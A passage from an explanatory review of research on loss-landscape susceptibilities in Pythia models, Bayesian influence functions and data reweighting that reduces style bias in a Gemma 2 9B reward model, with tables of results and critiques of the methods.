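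The researchers also tested whether the loss landscape was doing any work. They repeated the measurement with nβ = 0, which leaves only Gaussian noise and the pull toward the checkpoint:

| Measurement on Pythia-14M | With the loss | Noise only |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters found | 510 | 288 |
| Average cluster size, in tokens | 976 | 567 |
| Variance explained by the first principal component | 71% | 87% |

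With noise alone, the components responded much more alike, and the opening and closing quotation marks no longer formed separate clusters, so the loss influenced the result at this size. But noise alone still produced more than half as many clusters as with the loss included.

### The same clusters in larger models

The study also measured susceptibilities in five larger Pythia models, up to 1.4 billion parameters. Its main check reused the 510 groups found in Pythia-14M and computed their conductance among the larger models' susceptibilities. Random sets of tokens have a conductance of about 1, and these groups scored significantly lower in every larger model, so their members still tended to be neighbours.

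This shows that the small model's patterns persist, but it can't reveal anything that only a larger model has learned. It is also a fairly easy test for some clusters. One consists of the word "will" in various contexts, which any measure that responds to token identity would keep together. Showing that the two uses of the asterisk stay separate at 1.4 billion parameters would be more convincing.

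When the researchers searched for clusters directly in the larger models, they found fewer, between 241 and 358, and most matched patterns already seen in Pythia-14M. A larger model should respond to more patterns, so the drop probably reflects the method more than the models. The researchers suggest that sampling is harder in more dimensions, that distances between longer lists of numbers are noisier, and that responses to more patterns may blur the clusters together. The counts are also close to the 288 clusters that noise alone produced in the small model. A noise-only run at 1.4 billion parameters would show whether the loss still influenced the samples at that size.

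The measurements took a lot of compute. The 1.4-billion-parameter model has 410 components, and running four separate chains of 16,000 steps for each one takes 26 million gradient steps. The run used 40 H200s for up to five days, or at most 4,800 GPU-hours.

### Bayesian influence functions

Influence functions are an older way to ask how a training example affects a model. The classical version calculates how the minimum of the loss would move if one example counted slightly more, and how this would change a measured quantity φ:

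−∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

Here ∇φ and ∇ℓ are the gradients of φ and of the example's loss, and H is the Hessian. A singular model has directions with no curvature, so H has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a constant to every eigenvalue.

The Bayesian influence function of Kreer and colleagues replaces this formula with −Cov(φ, ℓ) over draws from the localized posterior. It differs from a susceptibility only in leaving out the subtraction of the average loss. In a quadratic valley, the draws form a Gaussian whose covariance matrix is (nβH + γI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. If both φ and ℓ change almost linearly over the distance the draws cover, the result is

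−∇φᵀ (nβH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ

which is the classical formula with the usual remedy built in. In a more complicated landscape, the covariance also includes effects that curvature misses. But in directions where the curvature is far below γ/nβ, the formula reduces to the product of the two gradients divided by γ. A researcher could compute that without sampling.

Kreer and colleagues compared their method with EK-FAC, a standard approximation that builds the inverse Hessian layer by layer from small matrices:

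| Test | Parameters | Speed | Accuracy in retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier on CIFAR-10 | 2 million | EK-FAC about 5 times faster | About equal |
| Pythia-14M, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text | 14 million | Not the main comparison | 0.11, against 0.22 for EK-FAC |
| Pythia-2.8B on text from the Pile | 2.8 billion | Sampling about 100 times faster | Not tested |

They retrained the image classifier 100 times on random subsets of the data and compared the real losses with the predicted ones. The sampling method did slightly better on small datasets and slightly worse on large ones, although the difference on large datasets was within the margin of error.

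The hundredfold speed advantage is for measuring the influence of 400 training sequences on 18 queries. Most of EK-FAC's time went to fitting its matrices on a million passages. It can reuse those matrices for later queries, so its disadvantage shrinks as the number of queries grows. Sampling works best when there are few queries or when the researcher wants the influence of every token on every other.

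No one retrained Pythia-2.8B to check the predictions, and the results for whole answers were hard to interpret. For one test answer, neither method picked out obviously related training passages. The evidence at this size therefore supports the claim that the method is fast, but not that it is accurate.

### From susceptibilities to training weights

Susceptibilities measure how a change in the data affects the observables. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use them in reverse, choosing a change in the observables and calculating which change in the data should produce it.

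In *Patterning in Practice*, the result is one weight for each training example. Let χ be the table of susceptibilities with a row for each observable and a column for each example, let χ_j be the column for example j, and let dμ be the list of desired changes. The weight is

ρ_j = 1 + α χ_jᵀ (χχᵀ)⁻¹ dμ

where α sets the strength. Of all the changes to the data that have the desired effect to first order, this is the smallest.

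In the earlier example, suppose the researcher wants to lower φ and sets dμ = −1. With one observable, χχᵀ is the sum of the squared susceptibilities, about 0.00073. At α = 0.01, example A gets a weight of 1.31 and B a weight of 0.79, so retraining would count A's loss more heavily and B's less.

With several observables, the inverse can amplify noise. If two observables respond almost identically to every example, raising one while lowering the other requires very large weights, which depend mostly on small differences between their responses that the sampler may have measured badly. Adding a constant before taking the inverse would limit this, but Wang and colleagues didn't test whether it would change their results.

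Wang and Murfet first tried the idea on small problems. In a 3-million-parameter language model, changing the weights of certain tokens sped up or delayed the formation of the induction circuit. In a bracket task, two algorithms fit the training data perfectly, one that checked the nesting and one that compared counts. Changing the data altered the share of trained models that learned each algorithm.

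### Correcting a 9-billion-parameter reward model

*Patterning in Practice*, published in September 2026, applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Wang and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned version as a reward model on Skywork-Reward-Preference, a public collection of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The model scores each response, and the training loss is low when the preferred response scores higher. They had 74,508 pairs after removing those that a processing step had made identical.

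Reward models trained on such data tend to favour long and heavily formatted responses. The benchmark RM-Bench measures this by pairing correct and incorrect responses written in different styles. The correct response has the more elaborate style in the Easy split, the two styles match in Normal, and the incorrect response is more elaborate in Hard. The original reward model chose correctly in 87.6 percent of Easy cases but only 42.4 percent of Hard cases, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

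The three observables were the losses on these splits. Wang and colleagues sampled around the trained model with RMSProp SGLD, using these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Chains × recorded draws | 4 × 100 |
| Steps between draws | 30 |
| Batch size | 16 pairs |
| Inverse temperature nβ | 300 |
| Localization γ | 50,000 |
| Step size ε | 10⁻⁷ |
| Compute | About 2,000 GPU-hours on B200s |

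These chains are better localized than most in earlier work. In flat directions, γ = 50,000 limits a weight's typical movement to about 0.0045, compared with 0.058 for γ = 300. Before preconditioning, the flattest directions need about 600 steps to settle, and each chain ran for 3,000.

For the main experiment, they asked for a higher loss on Easy, a lower loss on Hard and a slightly lower loss on Normal. The calculated weights averaged 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.56. About 5 percent were negative, and for those pairs the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses. They then retrained from Gemma 2 9B with five random seeds. A second experiment split each observable by subject, giving fifteen observables in all. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with standard errors:

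| Measure | Three observables | Fifteen observables |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | −14.0 ± 1.4 | −5.6 ± 0.9 |
| RM-Bench Normal | −1.5 ± 0.4 | +0.6 ± 0.5 |
| RM-Bench Hard | +14.2 ± 1.2 | +10.2 ± 1.2 |
| RM-Bench overall | −0.4 ± 0.4 | +1.7 ± 0.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | −1.4 ± 0.4 | −4.3 ± 0.5 |

With three observables, the accuracy gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17. The model became less biased but no more accurate overall. Hard accuracy rose by 36 points on chat questions but by only 0.3 on code.

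A preference for shorter responses doesn't reproduce the result. The difference in length between the two responses correlated with the weights at only −0.23. When Wang and colleagues built weights from length alone, Hard accuracy rose by 30 points, but Easy accuracy fell by 41 and RewardBench 2 accuracy by 9.4. They ran this comparison once and didn't tune it, so a weaker correction for length might have done better.

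### What the retraining confirms

The retrained models moved in the requested direction on both Easy and Hard, which is the strongest evidence so far that sampling a model of this size yields useful information. Retraining doesn't involve the sampler, so a shared sampling error can't explain the agreement.

The theory predicted the direction of the change better than its size. Linear response assumes a small change in the data, but these weights were large enough that the predicted shifts in loss were about as big as the losses themselves. The researchers therefore chose the strength and the target by trying several combinations. A second combination from the same search also worked, gaining 9.2 points on Hard and losing 6.8 on Easy, so the result doesn't depend on a single setting. In the main experiment, Normal accuracy fell slightly even though the target included a lower Normal loss.

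The researchers also used the same benchmark questions to define the target and then to measure success. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark, but they looked at its results when choosing the settings. All five seeds used the same weights, so the standard errors don't include sampling noise in the susceptibilities.

The experiment may not have needed a sampler. With these settings, γ/nβ is a curvature of about 167. In directions flatter than that, the covariance is nearly a product of gradients, which takes far less compute than sampling. Wang and colleagues tested weights based on length, but not weights based on gradient products or on draws from pure noise. Comparing against either of these would show how much the loss landscape contributed.

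The study also examined only one checkpoint, at the end of fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether susceptibilities at this scale can reveal when a structure forms.

### A side effect on safety prompts

Some RM-Bench prompts sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The correct response to these prompts is a helpful answer, and the incorrect one is a refusal. In the three-observable experiment, accuracy on the Easy version of these prompts fell from 96.3 to 52.2 percent.

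Since every training pair has its own weight, Wang and colleagues could look for the cause. In 2,112 pairs, the preferred response was an answer at least twice as long as the rejected refusal. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, and 27 percent of them had negative weights, so the retrained model learned to prefer the refusal in those cases. Length explained about 60 percent of the reduction in weight.

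To test this explanation, they set the weights of these pairs back to 1 and retrained. The drop on the safety prompts shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, while the gain on Hard stayed about the same at 14.6. These pairs therefore caused most of the drop. With fifteen observables, which covered the safety prompts separately, the drop on those prompts was only 1.7 points, but the drop on RewardBench 2 was larger.

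### Reusing the weights at other sizes

Wang and colleagues then used the weights from Gemma 2 9B to train three other models, without computing any new susceptibilities. These are the changes for the three-observable weights:

| Model | Hard | Easy | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +16.0 ± 1.0 | −17.7 ± 2.3 | −3.2 ± 0.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +14.2 ± 1.2 | −14.0 ± 1.4 | −1.4 ± 0.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +13.6 ± 0.8 | −16.0 ± 1.2 | −2.2 ± 0.4 |
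| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.8 ± 1.6 | −2.1 ± 1.1 | −0.6 ± 0.5 |

The weights worked about as well on the smaller and larger Gemma models as on the one they came from. On Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B, the gain on Hard was less than two standard errors. The weights therefore seem to capture something about how the Gemma models learn from these data. If they described only the data, they should have helped Llama too.

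Researchers working on large models could run the compute-intensive sampling on a smaller model from the same family. If weights from the 2B model also worked at 27B, the sampling would take less than a third of the compute it took at 9B, but the study didn't try this. It also didn't run a sampler at 27B, so its result at that size supports reusing the weights but doesn't show whether sampling would work there. Computing susceptibilities separately at 2B, 9B and 27B and comparing each pair would test both.
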